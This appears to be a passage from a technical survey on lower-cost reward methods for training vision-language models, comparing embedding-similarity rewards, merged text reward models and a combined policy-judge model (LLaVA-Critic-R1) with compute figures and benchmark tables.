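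DPO needs less memory, but the whole process can still take a lot of compute. Collecting preference pairs for RLAIF-V took 48 hours on eight A100s, or 384 GPU-hours, and DPO training took another 48 GPU-hours.

Engineering effort is harder to measure, but failed runs give some idea of it. The *Spatial-IQ* project used about 5,000 GPU-hours, including early attempts, failures and a replication on another model. That is dozens of times what one of its 7B runs used. PPO adds a critic that developers have to tune and monitor. GRPO removes the critic, but developers still have to copy new weights from the training GPUs to the GPUs that generate responses, and keep both groups busy. Ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset avoids this work.

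### Similarity to a reference answer

A developer can also use a much smaller reward model. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) used an embedding model with 22 million parameters, about a three-hundredth of the size of a 7B reward model. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For open-ended questions, the reward was the cosine similarity between the response's vector and that of a reference answer. For questions with checkable answers, rules scored the responses. Gulhane and Indurthi trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with a version of GRPO and averaged each result over three runs.

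| Reward | MathVerse | MATH-Vision | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.8 | 21.7 | 61.3 | 47.8 |
| 7B reward model only | 41.0 | 22.3 | 63.7 | 47.8 |
| Rules and embedding model | 40.3 | 23.9 | 67.4 | 46.3 |
| Rules and 7B reward model | 41.9 | 25.9 | 67.4 | 48.0 |

(One of the paper's tables swaps the headings for MMMU and the harder MMMU-Pro. These figures follow the others.)

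The embedding model came within about two points of the 7B reward model on every test here. However, rules supplied the reward for 76% of the training questions, and the comparison has no run with rules alone, so the embedding model may have contributed very little. These benchmarks also have checkable answers, while learned rewards are mainly used to improve open-ended answers.

A similarity reward can give a wrong answer a high score. "The bus is red" and "The bus is blue" are nearly the same sentence, and the embedding model doesn't receive the image, so it can't check the color. The reward also requires a reference answer to every question, and it gives a lower score to a response that improves on the reference by saying something different.

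### Merging in a text reward model

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, built a reward model for images without any training. They combined Llama-3.2-Vision, an 11B VLM, with an 8B reward model for text. Both descend from the same language model, so their weights correspond one to one. The simplest version averages the two sets. Task arithmetic instead adds up what each model learned:

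$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda(\theta_{\text{VLM}} - \theta_0) + \lambda(\theta_{\text{RM}} - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original language model and $\lambda$ scales both changes. The merged model keeps the VLM's vision encoder and the reward model's scoring layer. A refinement called DARE drops many of the changes at random and scales up the rest to compensate.

The researchers tested each judge on VL-RewardBench and then had it choose the best of eight responses. TextVQA asks about writing in photographs.

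| Judge | VL-RewardBench | TextVQA, best of 8 | MMMU-Pro, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 48.2 | 29.2 |
| VLM alone | 42.9 | 46.4 | 28.8 |
| Text reward model alone | 38.9 | 42.6 | 29.8 |
| Simple average | 51.0 | 54.7 | 27.8 |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 59.7 | 58.8 | 30.3 |
| The same, without the image | 44.5 | 36.2 | 32.1 |

Both original models scored below chance on VL-RewardBench, but the best merged model scored well above it. The merged model's scores fell on the first two tests when the image was removed, which shows that it uses the image on at least those tests. On MMMU-Pro, it did slightly better without the image.

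Merging took 1.5 to 6 hours of processor time for each method, including the search for good settings, and testing the settings took about 1.5 hours on one consumer GPU. Merging probably saves the most by reducing the need for image preference labels, although the researchers used 400 pairs from RLAIF-V to choose the settings. It does not reduce the compute needed to score responses, because the merged model is as large as the original VLM.

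It is also less accurate than trained reward models such as BaseReward, which scored more than 20 points higher on VL-RewardBench. Li, Lin and colleagues did not try their model in PPO, partly because they lacked the computing resources.

### One model as policy and judge

A third option is to train a single model to do both jobs. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 40,000 labelled comparisons. Here "critic" means a judge of finished responses, not PPO's value network. The model reasons in writing, then names the better response or declares a tie. It is trained with GRPO, with 90% of the reward for matching the label and 10% for using the right format.

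Training on comparisons also made the model better at answering questions itself. The next table compares its average scores with those of ThinkLite-VL, which started from the same model but trained on ordinary questions.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General image questions | Image reasoning | Charts | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 42.1 | 73.3 | 61.3 |
| Format reward only | 57.4 | 43.9 | 73.0 | 62.6 |
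| Comparisons (LLaVA-Critic-R1) | 60.7 | 45.8 | 74.5 | 68.1 |
| Questions (ThinkLite-VL) | 60.2 | 46.9 | 75.2 | 57.2 |
| Comparisons, then questions | 59.5 | 46.7 | 75.4 | 62.9 |
| Questions, then comparisons | 61.4 | 47.7 | 75.6 | 64.9 |

Training with the format reward alone produced about half of the improvement in image reasoning, so that half came from learning to reason before answering. It did not produce the gains on general questions and charts, which suggests that the model learned something about reading images from judging responses.

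LLaVA-Critic-R1 can also choose among its own responses. With 128 responses per question, this raised its MMMU score from 55.2 to 66.4, while taking the most common answer raised it to 60.0. On MathVision, the score rose from 30.6 to 44.1 with the model's own choices and to 32.9 with the most common answer. This method takes a lot of compute, since the model writes 128 responses and then 127 comparisons for each question. Better selection could still raise the MMMU score considerably, because at least one of the 128 responses was correct on 95.9% of the questions.

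A policy that judges itself during training would need no separate reward model in memory, but it would still have to score the responses. Its judgement might also get worse with training. Training on ordinary questions lowered the judging score from 61.3 to 57.2 for the original model and from 68.1 to 62.9 for LLaVA-Critic-R1. A developer could avoid this by using a frozen copy of the model as the judge. If the same copy also served as the reference model, training would take no more memory than GRPO with rule-based rewards.
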